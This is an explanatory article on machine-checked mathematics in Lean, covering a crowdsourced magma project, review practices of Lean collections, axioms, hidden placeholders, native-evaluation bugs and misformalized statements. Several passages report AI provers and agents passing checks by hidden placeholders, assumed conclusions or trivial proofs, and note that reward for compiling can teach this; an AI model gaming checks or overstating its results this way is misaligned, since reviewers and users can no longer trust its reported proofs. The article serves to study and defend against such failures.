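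A magma that satisfies 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 refutes 100 × 4,594 = 459,400 implications. Participants searched all magmas with up to four elements and found 524 that together refute more than 13.6 million implications. Some other implications took months of work. To show that law 1729 does not imply law 817, several contributors combined a number of techniques and wrote just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

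Hartnett reports that volunteers resolved more than 99% of the questions within days, and that 238 remained a month later. At the end of March 2025, the participants had been stuck on the last four for several weeks. They finished on 14 April. About 37% of the implications are true.

More than fifty people contributed, many of them strangers to one another. The final report lists 34 authors, seven of them without an affiliation. Bolan and colleagues say that ordinary collaboration, in which a few people who know each other discuss and cross-check their work, would not have scaled to such a group. Participants had less reason to trust each other and produced too much for anyone to read.

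Participants also used software they did not trust, including automated theorem provers such as Vampire and Prover9. These programs take a list of assumptions and a conjecture and search for a proof without further help. Because the provers are complicated and can contain bugs, participants wrote scripts that converted their output into Lean proofs so that the kernel could check them.

Language models contributed little, although some participants had hoped they would write many of the proofs. They helped with code for the project's websites and completed lines of Lean. In one notable success, ChatGPT guessed a complete set of rules for simplifying expressions under one of the laws. Once people had verified them, these rules settled every implication from that law.

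A separate experiment shows why accurate predictions could not replace proofs in the project. Participants trained a small neural network on part of the results, and it predicted the rest with 99.7% accuracy. At that rate, about 66,000 answers across the whole table would be wrong, and the predictions alone would not reveal which ones.

### How submissions reached the project, and what could still go wrong

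The organisers posted tasks on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and contributors claimed them with a comment. A script prevented two people from claiming the same task. When a contributor submitted a solution, other scripts compiled the whole project and ran two programs that recheck finished Lean proofs. As far as the participants knew, no project had used one of these programs, lean4lean, in this way before. Submissions could use only certain axioms, partly as a precaution against AI tools that might exploit a loophole. This ruled out native evaluation, which settles a computation by running compiled code instead of having the kernel work it out. If a submission passed, a maintainer reviewed it and added it to the project.

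Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the same method. A comparable group, the Busy Beaver Challenge, also accepted contributions from the public. Its members analysed about 180 million simple computing machines and found that the longest a five-state machine of this kind can run before stopping is 47,176,870 steps. They wrote the final proof in Rocq.

Bolan and colleagues acknowledge that people still had to review the statements and definitions, and that the kernel did not check every entry in the final table. Compiling 22 million theorems would have taken too long, so the project proved 10,657 implications and 586,925 non-implications in Lean, less than 3% of the total. A program outside Lean derived the others, mostly by chaining results, such as concluding that law A implies law C because A implies B and B implies C. In principle, someone could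 carry out this simple reasoning inside Lean, but the finished table relies on the program having no bugs.

Other tools could mislead people before a proof reached the kernel. The report gives the example of a small indexing error that produces many false conjectures and wastes volunteers' time. The scripts that ran Lean and the extra checkers had not been formally proved correct either, so only testing and user reports could find errors in them.

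If a Prover9 user leaves out the words "for all x", the program supplies them, but it applies them to the whole formula instead of the part where x appears. This can turn "if every student passes, the class gets a prize" into "if any student passes, the class gets a prize", which makes the prize much easier to win. Participants made mistakes like this and obtained false proofs when working on whether law 677 implies law 255 for finite magmas. The question was still open when the report appeared in December 2025. The kernel can catch such an error only after someone tries to turn the result into a Lean proof of the intended statement.

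Valid work could also be badly organised. Contributors developed a theory of "free magmas" before they noticed that Mathlib already had one, and by then they thought the code was not worth rewriting. The report attributes some of these design problems to having too few maintainers at the start, and recommends assembling a team before inviting the public. It compares maintainers to the senior scientists of a large experiment. Maintainers must understand the mathematics and software well enough to make technical decisions, and they spend most of their time organising other people's work.

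The order in which people tried things may also have affected what they learned. Participants worked out an elaborate theory of law 854 before someone found finite counterexamples that made it unnecessary. If the counterexamples had come first, nobody would have found the theory. Automated provers may have settled other questions so early that nobody looked for a more interesting proof.

Opinions differed on whether the questions deserved so much effort. The mathematician John Baez called the project "a colossal waste of time", though he said he felt the same way about college football. Tao later asked him about magma cohomology, a construction that participants had found and named during the project. Baez, an expert on the established theory it resembles, had never seen it before.

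### What people review after the check passes

Mathlib, Tau Ceti, Lean Pool and Palomar all collect work that the kernel has accepted, but they differ in who may write it and what happens to it afterwards.

| Collection | Who writes the Lean code | Who judges it after the check | What acceptance means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People, increasingly with AI tools | Human experts | The code is general and well designed, and maintainers will keep it working |
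| Tau Ceti | AI only | AI reviewers, using criteria that people wrote | The code fits a plan that people approved, and others can build on it |
| Lean Pool | People and AI | Mostly a language model | A complete project proves a known result, and AI agents keep it working |
| Palomar | People and AI | A language model | One fixed version proves the statement on display |

Mathlib has the strictest review. Lean Community's *How to contribute to mathlib* requires every change to pass automated tests and be approved by a maintainer. The tests exclude missing proofs, so reviewers look for other problems. According to Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*, experts in the relevant mathematics and experts in Lean review the code so that users can trust that the definitions and statements are what a mathematician would expect.

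Reviewers also ask whether a result is general enough. Suppose a contributor proves a theorem for compact spaces, but it also holds for other spaces. The proof is valid, but everyone who uses the theorem will first have to show that their space is compact. Reviewers prefer the version without the unnecessary assumption, even if it takes much more work. Similarly, Mathlib's theory of manifolds covers infinite-dimensional ones, which most textbooks leave out.

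Maintainers are also cautious because accepting code commits them to keeping it working indefinitely as Lean and the rest of the library change. Their slogan is that having no placeholders is "a starting point, not an end point".

*Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) lists what happened each time the archive moved to a newer version of Lean. In one upgrade, 100 of 143 projects stopped compiling, and in another, 97 of 191 did. A theorem remains true when its file stops compiling, but nobody can import it into new work until someone repairs the file. The archive therefore has to maintain proofs it has already accepted, while a journal has no comparable duty to the papers it has published.

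Human review on this scale is slow. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman describes a growing pool of submissions waiting for Mathlib's reviewers and says AI coding tools account for part of it. Ilin worries that Mathlib grows only at a steady rate while AI output rises much faster. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin suggested putting AI-written code in a separate library called "merely true". A contributor could then publish a correct result without taking time from the people who maintain a carefully designed library.

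### Collections built for AI contributions

Tau Ceti, an experiment by the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, accepts only code written by AI. People write roadmaps that set out the mathematics to formalise, and other people review them. AI agents then write the code and submit it in pieces of at most 3,000 added lines.

Other AI systems review each submission against rubrics that people wrote and continue to revise. They use these to look for misformalizations (statements whose formal meaning differs from their apparent meaning) and for theorems that are true only because their assumptions can never hold. Separate rubrics cover generality, naming, attribution and reuse. A review ends in a block, a request for changes or an approval. In December 2026, the automatic reviews were switched off and contributors were starting reviews by hand.

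Tau Ceti describes AI-written definitions as untrustworthy at first. The organisers expect confidence to grow with use, as it does in ordinary mathematics. If a definition is wrong, people should have difficulty when they try to prove the expected theorems about it or connect it with another field. This is a reasonable hope for a definition that much later work relies on, but it helps little with one that nobody uses. The organisers are also building tools to audit long chains of definitions and testing ways to compare the quality of AI reviews.

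Lean Pool is an archive of separate projects. It accepts complete formalisations of known results, whoever wrote them, as long as they have no missing proofs and use no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Of the 211 projects it held in September 2026, people had written the proofs in 70, AI in 102, and both in 39. By late November, Lean Pool's *lean-pool* listed 406 projects with 14.9 million lines of Lean, more than four times as many lines as in September. Each project has a card that lists its authors and explains its main results in ordinary language, so whoever did the work is still named even when an AI agent imports it.

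A language model has checked whether submissions' formal statements match their advertised results, and has assessed their novelty, significance and code quality. Most of its recorded reviews approved the submission. The others raised problems such as mismatched statements, incomplete results and missing attribution. Maintainers later accepted some of these submissions and closed others. Nobody independently judged whether the reviews were right, so it is unknown how many wrong statements got through. This account also comes from a paper in which Ilin wrote only one page and AI produced almost all the rest.

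Such reviews can be expensive. The median estimated cost was 20 cents for 285 older reviews and 89 dollars for six newer ones, which were done under a different arrangement.

Palomar opened in August 2026 as a public registry. It uses the format that Morrison had suggested in the forum debate a year earlier. In his announcement, *Palomar*, Tao (2026) compares the registry to a preprint server and says a submission has three main parts. A short challenge file states the results in Lean, a solution of any length proves them, and a third file describes them in ordinary language.

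Palomar then performs two checks. The first is mechanical and establishes that the solution proves exactly what the challenge file states. The second uses a language model to assess whether the ordinary description appears to match the formal statement and whether the submission meets some minimum standards. The model's answers may vary from one run to the next. Tao stresses that the two checks together fall well short of human peer review. He tested the process with his own formalisation of Sendov's conjecture, which concerns the roots of polynomials.

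To keep the human part of the work small, Palomar limits the challenge file to 1,000 lines and lets it use definitions from only a few shared libraries. The solution may use almost anything, because the kernel checks it. If the statement relies on definitions from Tau Ceti, the registry flags this prominently, since readers then have more to trust. Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* publishes the exact statement of each result and the reviewer's comments, so readers can make the comparison themselves.

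### Human judgement as the new bottleneck

Reading a large collection is a lot of work even when people read only the statements. In September 2026, Lean Pool's 3.2 million lines supported 837 main results, each with a statement and the definitions it relies on. Someone who wants to use a single result may need an afternoon to read these. Volunteers who want to vouch for the whole collection have to read them for every result, and the number of projects nearly doubled in the next two months.

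AI has also sped up the part of the work that a kernel can check. Tao now leads a project to formalise explicit numerical estimates in number theory. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) describes a June 2026 post in which he said that AI was completing almost every task he set within hours. A few weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks for similar tasks. Tao still had to choose the tasks himself.

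Tao had chosen the subject partly with this in mind. In *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (2026), he notes that the estimates keep changing as methods improve, and that many of the intermediate results would be of no interest to Mathlib. The work was also unlikely to compete with projects led by people. For these reasons, he considered it suitable for more AI assistance than he would usually advise.

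Tau Ceti's organisers make a similar judgement about students. They are willing to delete plans or finished code that overlap with a project a student has announced. The deleted proofs may be valid, but doctoral students need topics of their own, which a kernel can't check for.

AI reviewers can take on some of this judgement, but their approval is weaker evidence than a kernel's. A language model has no fixed rules for comparing a formal statement with an English description, and it may miss the same subtle error as the model that wrote the statement. Its comments are most useful for finding problems that a person can then confirm.

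In *Definition of a peer-reviewed formalization*, loefflerd proposes reserving the term "peer-reviewed formalization" for Lean code that an independent expert has judged satisfactory, starting with whether later projects can easily build on it. The expert would have to give their name or belong to an established body. Readers would again have to trust a person, the reviewer, but the author could still be anyone.

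## What does a checked proof still assume?

A kernel can check that a theorem follows from its axioms, but not whether the axioms are true. An expert who approves the formalization also assumes that they are. If an axiom is false, Lean accepts proofs of false statements, such as the proof of 2 = 5 in the *Axioms* chapter of its reference manual.

Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a proof depends on. The list is empty for the theorem about swapping a pair. Ordinary mathematics in Lean usually relies on at least one of three standard axioms: `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`.

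### Lean's three standard axioms

The axiom `propext` (propositional extensionality) makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. For any whole number n, "n is odd" and "n² is odd" imply each other, so the axiom lets a user replace one with the other inside any larger statement. Users can justify the replacement without the axiom if the larger statement uses only words such as "and" and "implies", but they need it for arbitrary properties of propositions. Lean's manual calls the axiom "relatively uncontroversial".

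`Quot.sound` lets users treat different objects as the same. The sequences 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … and 1, 1, 1, … approach the same number, so a mathematician who builds the real numbers from such sequences wants both to represent 1. Lean's quotient construction forms a new type from an old type and a relation between its members, and `Quot.sound` makes related members equal in the new type. Teaching notes from the research project Lean Forward list the integers and the real numbers among the types constructed this way. Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains that quotients also imply that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.

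`Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one member and returns a member, without giving a way to compute it. Together with the other two axioms, it implies that every proposition is either true or false (the law of excluded middle).

Most mathematicians accept all three axioms because they already reason this way. Standard set theory treats functions with the same outputs as the same function and includes an axiom of choice, and many proofs by contradiction need excluded middle. Constructive mathematicians object because they want a proof that something exists to provide a way to compute it, so they find it useful to know when a proof's axiom list omits `Classical.choice`.

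The list of axioms describes one proof, and another proof of the same theorem might need fewer. The manual's example is a program that returns n if n is odd and n + 1 otherwise. An automatic tactic proves that the output is always odd, using all three axioms.

### Could the axioms contradict each other?

Axioms that seem reasonable separately can be inconsistent together. In some programming languages, a function that works on lists of every type must treat all types alike, so replacing each item in a list and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function first. This principle is useful there, but adding it to Lean as an axiom causes a contradiction.

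The contradiction comes from a function that excluded middle lets users define. It returns the empty list if the items are natural numbers, and otherwise returns the list unchanged. For a list with one item of another type, the result depends on whether the function is applied before or after a rule that replaces any item of that type with 42. Replacing the item first gives the list [42], which the function turns into the empty list. Applying the function first leaves the list unchanged, and the replacement then gives [42].

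Logicians translate Lean's type theory into set theory to show that the three standard axioms don't conflict like this. Hales points mathematicians to Benjamin Werner's 1997 paper "Sets in Types, Types in Sets", which expresses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, in the family of type theories that Lean belongs to. The paper also translates a version of that type theory into ZFC with added inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the ordinary operations of set theory can't reach them from smaller sets.

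Mario Carneiro studied Lean's theory in his master's thesis. When Ozdemir (2023) asked on the Lean forum whether Lean was sound, Carneiro replied that Lean 3 is consistent if ZFC with countably many inaccessible cardinals is. Lean 4 has since changed some details of the theory. When Ho (2024) asked about using the axioms together in *Consistency of choice + fun ext + prop ext axioms*, another user recommended Carneiro's thesis as the best reference.

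The translation interprets each type as a set. A false proposition becomes the empty set, and a true one becomes a fixed set whose single element stands for its proof. If the rules of the logic give a term some type, the term becomes an element of that type's set. A proof of `False` would be an element of the empty set, so there can't be one. The axioms also hold in this interpretation. For example, equivalent propositions become the same set, as `propext` requires.

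The translation needs inaccessible cardinals because Lean arranges types in an infinite sequence of universes, each a member of the next. For each universe, the translation needs a set large enough to contain everything users can build inside that universe. Universes are part of Lean's rules, so they do not appear in a theorem's list of axioms. Even a theorem with an empty list depends on those rules.

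This is a proof of relative consistency, meaning that if Lean's logic contained a contradiction, so would the set theory used in the translation. Set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals and much stronger assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction, which is evidence that these assumptions are consistent but does not prove it.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 why no proof can close this gap completely. His second incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent system that can do basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Such a system cannot prove its own consistency. In outline:

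1. Gödel constructs a sentence G which is true exactly when the system has no proof of G.
2. If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G.
3. The system can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves "if this system is consistent, then G".
4. If it also proved that it is consistent, it would prove G, which step 2 rules out.

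A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent, but then the stronger system's consistency is in question. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. The correctness proof of a verified checker also depends on assumptions.

For some theorems, a reader needs to assume only that the logic is consistent. If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be particular positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n greater than 2. Lean could verify that equation by calculation, which together with the existing proof would give a contradiction. So anyone who believes that Lean's logic is consistent, and that the kernel applied it correctly, should also believe Fermat's Last Theorem, whatever they think of infinite sets.

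### How a missing proof travels upward

Lean also marks missing proofs with an axiom. When someone writes `sorry`, the elaborator inserts `sorryAx`, an axiom that provides a member of any type and therefore a proof of any proposition. The kernel then accepts the theorem as it would any other theorem that uses an axiom.

In the earlier example about odd numbers, `odd_times_odd` has a placeholder instead of a proof, and `odd_square` cites it. A third theorem can use `odd_square` to prove that the fourth power of an odd number is odd:

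```
theorem odd_fourth (n : ℕ) (hn : Odd n) :
    Odd ((n * n) * (n * n)) :=
  odd_square (n * n) (odd_square n hn)
```

This theorem looks finished because neither its proof nor the proof of `odd_square`, the only theorem it cites, contains a placeholder. Lean's warning appears at `odd_times_odd`, which may be in a file the reader never opens. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, the editor still puts blue double check marks next to a theorem like `odd_fourth`, because the marks cover only that theorem's own proof.

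`#print axioms odd_fourth` finds the gap. It follows the references from `odd_fourth` to `odd_square`, then to `odd_times_odd`, and there it reaches `sorryAx`. It works in the same way when there are thousands of theorems in between. The names in the list tell the reader what to do next:

| Name in the list | What the proof relies on | What a reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| `propext`, `Quot.sound`, `Classical.choice` | Lean's standard axioms | Accept them, unless a constructive proof is needed |
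| `sorryAx` | A step that nobody has proved | Treat the proof as unfinished |
| A name containing `_native` | The result of running compiled code | Decide whether to trust the compiler and that code |
| Any other name | An assumption that someone added | Read it as carefully as the theorem |

A project can store the list of axioms it expects for a theorem and have Lean report an error if the list changes, so an update to someone else's library cannot add an axiom unnoticed. The manual recommends the command for honest work, but a deliberately deceptive file needs stronger checks.

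Even an honest author can leave a gap that the list doesn't show. Suppose someone deletes `odd_times_odd` and instead adds a hypothesis to `odd_fourth` that the product of two odd numbers is always odd. `sorryAx` disappears from the list because the assumption, still unproved, is now part of the theorem's statement.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 63-day project in which AI agents formalised a theorem from quantum complexity theory. On 29 April only one visible placeholder for a missing proof remained, but 114 of the 283 planned items were still unfinished. In one lemma, the agents had assumed the existence of an object they were supposed to construct. When they restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose from one to ten, which reflected the remaining work more accurately. They removed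 the last placeholder on 23 May, and the final library uses only the standard axioms.

### The audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) reports an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled AI proofs because they relied on a placeholder. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention the audit in their survey of agent swarms. Bodla and Yang were testing a search method in which an AI model proposes intermediate steps and Lean's verdicts guide the next attempts. They compared it with asking the model for complete proofs.

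Bodla and Yang's test server compiled each proof and searched its text for the placeholder `sorry`. They then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that passed, and found that one of their three models, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had produced proofs that depended on `sorryAx` although `sorry` was not in the file. A tactic had inserted the placeholder without the usual warning. All of these proofs were for problems from PutnamBench, a collection based on an undergraduate mathematics competition.

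| How the model was used | Attempts per problem | Problems that seemed solved | Rejected by the audit | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Complete proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Guided search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Guided search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

When the model wrote complete proofs, quadrupling the number of attempts seemed to solve five more problems but solved only one more. One rejected proof, about towers of powers of 2, had the outline of a proof by induction, with a base case, an inductive step and a conclusion, but a placeholder stood in for part of the inductive step.

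The kernel correctly accepted proofs that used a declared axiom. The fault was in the test server, which did not read the list of axioms. The figure of 19 out of 44 comes from one small model on one benchmark and is not typical of AI proofs. The audit found no such proofs from the other two models on any of the four benchmarks.

DeepSeek had already described the behaviour, for an older version of Lean, in its technical report on the model. Even so, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) found at least three affected proofs among those DeepSeek claimed. The paper recommends checking the axioms during training as well as in tests. Otherwise, a model rewarded for each proof that compiles can learn to produce placeholders.

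### Axioms that people add

The simplest way to misuse an added axiom is to assume the conclusion. If a file declares P as an axiom, a one-line proof of P can cite it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore advise benchmark organisers to forbid axioms in problem files and in everything those files import.

Authors may also have honest reasons to add an axiom. A new proof may depend on a famous theorem whose proof takes hundreds of pages, and formalising those pages first might take years. The author can declare the old theorem as an axiom and prove the new theorem from it. Lean then checks everything except the old theorem, which appears in the list of axioms. Rute accepts using an axiom to isolate an important earlier result, but warns that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

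Rute's claim, taken literally, implies that three added axioms make a proof eight times as hard to trust, which seems too pessimistic as an estimate of the risk. By the union bound, three axioms that each have a 1% chance of being wrong add at most 3 percentage points to the total risk. But Rute is also considering whether anyone will think the proof is worth looking at. A reader has to find each assumed result in the literature and compare it with the formal version, and few people will do this many times for an unknown author.

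A small mistake in an axiom can also do more damage than the same mistake in a theorem. For example, every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. If an author declares this as an axiom but forgets "greater than 1", the axiom is false, because 1 has no prime factor, and every statement can then be proved from it. If the author makes the same mistake in a theorem, they will be unable to prove it.

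An author can instead make the old result a hypothesis of the new theorem, which then has the form "if this result holds, so does that one". A false hypothesis makes that theorem useless but doesn't affect other theorems. But the assumption no longer appears in the list of axioms, so readers have to notice it in the theorem's statement.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes managing large numbers of added axioms by sorting them into mathematical results still to be proved, assumptions about cryptography, and judgements made by people or AI models. An auditor can then see what each certificate depends on and reject any that uses an axiom outside an approved set.

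### Native evaluation

The kernel is often slow at long calculations. Native evaluation runs compiled code instead, and Lean accepts the result as an axiom.

Relying on compiled code adds a lot to the trusted base. The compiler and the tools that turn its output into machine code must be correct. Lean's libraries also contain fast, hand-written replacements for some definitions, and each replacement must give the same results as the original. According to Lean's guide, the method is generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics, but it can produce invalid proofs whenever the compiled code and the kernel give different results.

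Through Lean 4.28, every such proof relied on the same general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Readers could see from it that the proof used compiled code, but not for which calculation. Since version 4.29, Lean's tactics have created a separate axiom for each calculation, and version 4.35 removed the old mechanism. In the manual's example, a proof that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500 comes with an axiom that states exactly this. A reader can check that sum another way instead of trusting the compiler in general.

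The list of axioms helps here only if Lean records these uses reliably. According to a history of past problems in Rute's forum thread, Carneiro found in October 2023 that native evaluation could prove False without the expected axiom appearing in the list. The history also mentions that the company Harmonic used native evaluation in its proofs of problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded that all were fine, but a bit scary because the compiled code had reported internal errors.

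In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, with blue check marks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the company's researchers were using GPT-5.6 to review code when they found a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. For certain extreme inputs, the function's definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole original. Ordinary evaluation, which follows the definition, therefore proved that the result was empty, while native evaluation, which runs the compiled version, proved that it was not. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

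The error was in the compiled code for a library function, which nothing had checked against the function's definition. Trail of Bits stress that the kernel worked correctly. The proof's list of axioms revealed the problem, because it contained a fourth axiom, with `_native` in its name, besides the three standard ones. Anyone who accepted only the standard three would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

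Large calculations can also avoid native evaluation, but this takes more work. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) is an example. The conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful, where a number is powerful if it is divisible by the square of each of its prime factors. 25 and 27 are powerful, but 26 is not, because it is divisible by 2 but not by 4.

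The proof was designed so that the kernel would do all the arithmetic. A single check of the numbers up to 10⁸ took 12.6 seconds, but a check up to 10⁹ needed too much memory to finish. The proof therefore divides the range into thousands of intervals, which the kernel checks separately, and shows that together they cover every case. The checks took about 46 hours of processor time and confirmed the conjecture below 10¹⁴ using only the three standard axioms. An ordinary program whose code nobody has verified had already searched up to 10²², a hundred million times further.

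## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A proof can use only Lean's three standard axioms, pass every check, and still prove the wrong theorem. The kernel checks that the proof proves the formal statement, but it can't check that the statement says what the author meant, because the author's intention isn't in the file. All it can check about the statement itself is that it's a well-formed proposition in which every symbol has a meaning.

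Kevin Buzzard, who writes the blog Xena, gives an example that looks at first like Fermat's Last Theorem. With the names changed, it reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

This defines a statement without proving it. In words, for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is at least 3, then xᵏ + yᵏ is different from zᵏ. Lean accepts the definition, but the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will even accept a proof that it is false, which only has to supply those numbers:

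```
theorem not_fermat : ¬ Fermat :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, so the statement must require x, y and z all to be positive. Requiring only z to be positive would still allow the counterexample 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

Buzzard expects any mathematician who knows Lean to spot this mistake. Even if everyone missed it at first, nobody could prove the statement, so someone would probably find the mistake while trying. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous because the proof can succeed. In a February 2026 post, Tao warned that a subtle error in the formal statement can allow a proof on a technicality, and that the risk is greater if AI wrote both the statement and the proof.

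### How statements go wrong

Many misformalizations involve edge cases, partly because a function in Lean must return a value for every input. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and x/0 and the square root of −1 are both 0 for real numbers. These conventions don't cause contradictions, but they can change what a statement means. For example, "Subtract 1 from a number, add 1, and you get the number back" is false for the natural number 0, because 0 − 1 + 1 is 1.

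Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, give an example from engineering. A system multiplies a known input by an unknown factor, and an engineer estimates the factor by dividing the output by the input. If the input is 0, the data can't determine the factor, but Lean's division still returns an estimate of 0. The statement that the estimate is exact is therefore false without the hypothesis that the input isn't 0.

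Sometimes the author puts a condition on the wrong variable. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* mentions a formal version of Problem 480 from the list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

Hypotheses can also contradict each other. The theorem then applies to nothing, and anyone can prove it from the contradiction. An early formal version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, had this flaw. The problem involved the smallest period N of a sequence, and the formal version required that no natural number below N be a period. But 0 is below N and counts as a period, because shifting any sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the requirement, so the theorem had a trivial proof that used no combinatorics.

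A definition may also have a familiar name but the wrong content. Suppose a file defines a space of functions that vanish outside some bounded interval and have a convergent power series around every point. The only function in this space is the one that is 0 everywhere, so a theorem about "every function in the space" would be about that one function. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found more ordinary mistakes of this kind in miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems. Some statements used the wrong Mathlib function, and others gave a variable the wrong type, such as a non-negative real number where the problem allowed any real number.

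A statement can also be correct but easier than the problem people associate with it. In February 2026 Austin Hatfield announced that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had solved one of the mathematician Ben Green's open problems in 178 seconds, the model's only success on 297 formal conjectures. Hatfield then learned from a reply on the Lean forum that the model had proved a trivial upper bound, which was already in the literature and had been labelled "open" by mistake. Hatfield promised to withdraw the claim (Hatfield 2026, *zero-trust AI benchmark*).

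The case of Erdős Problem 124 is less clear. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of it in 2025. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that this version was weaker than what Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about the collection that contained the statement, reports that the statement had an unintended extra hypothesis but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Both accounts can be true, because a proof that doesn't use the extra hypothesis also proves the statement without it, but that statement may still be weaker than what Erdős intended.

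In some cases the translation is faithful and the original text is wrong. Mejari and colleagues formalised a textbook lemma about recovering random noise from the output of a filter. Lean required them to justify rearranging an infinite sum, which led them to a counterexample. Suppose the filter outputs each noise value minus half the previous one. If every value is half the one before, the output is always 0, and nobody can recover the noise from it. Such a sequence has probability 0 under the book's assumptions, so the lemma holds "almost surely", a qualification the textbook omitted.

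Mathematicians also leave out conditions that seem too obvious to mention. Erdős Problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If one such power divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. After several attempts to formalise the question, people added three conditions to the informal version, including one that rules out this case.

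### How common are misformalizations?

Formal Conjectures, an open project run by Google DeepMind, contains 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. Its contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations. In at least 83% of these, the informal statement was accurate and explicit, so most of the mistakes happened in translation into Lean. The count leaves out mistakes that nobody has found, so it is not an error rate.

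Other studies examined a fixed set of statements. In one, *Magenta* (2026), an AI system translated 30 competition problems into Lean many times, and a language model judged the translations that Lean accepted.

| Source | Statements | Who or what checked them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formal Conjectures* | 100 from the collection's first frozen release | People and language models | 14 unfaithful |
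| *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* | 488 competition problems | People | 16 impossible to prove |
| *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* | 5,560 problems in a set called FormalMath | Automatic checkers | 141 defects, each with a machine-checked certificate |
| *Magenta* | AI translations that Lean had accepted | A language model | 67% rejected |

These rates are hard to compare. The automatic checkers certify only clear-cut defects, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses, so they miss most subtle errors. The *Magenta* figure depends on the judgement of a language model, which may have rejected good translations. But the difference between reviewed and unreviewed statements is large. Of every 1,000 translations in *Magenta*, Lean accepted about 666 and the judge accepted about 219. This is good evidence that compiling is a poor test of whether an AI-written statement is faithful.

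Of the 14 unfaithful statements in Formal Conjectures, seven differ slightly from the original but are at least as hard to prove, four are impossible to prove as written, and three are weaker than intended. A valid proof rules out the four impossible ones, so the three weak statements are the main danger. The rate of unfaithful statements may be higher for research problems, because half of the sample was simpler items such as textbook facts and tests.

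Misformalizations also distort AI provers' scores in both directions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran two provers on 20 problems with certified defects. Neither solved any, but after people corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two. In a different set, where some statements had been too weak, corrections lowered the scores.

### How much a reader has to check

A formal statement includes every definition it uses, so a short theorem can require a lot of reading. Mathlib already had the definitions needed to state the Riemann hypothesis, but it lacks several needed for the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, including the cycle class map. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture proposed for Formal Conjectures relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, all of which serve only to state the conjecture.

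The classification of finite simple groups has an even longer proof. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 "sporadic" groups outside those families. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

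In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean version. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project drew on 715 papers and books.

The agents found many errors in the published work. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses, but 34 needed more substantial attention. The worst was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) says in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom's proof uses a different argument to avoid the flawed one.

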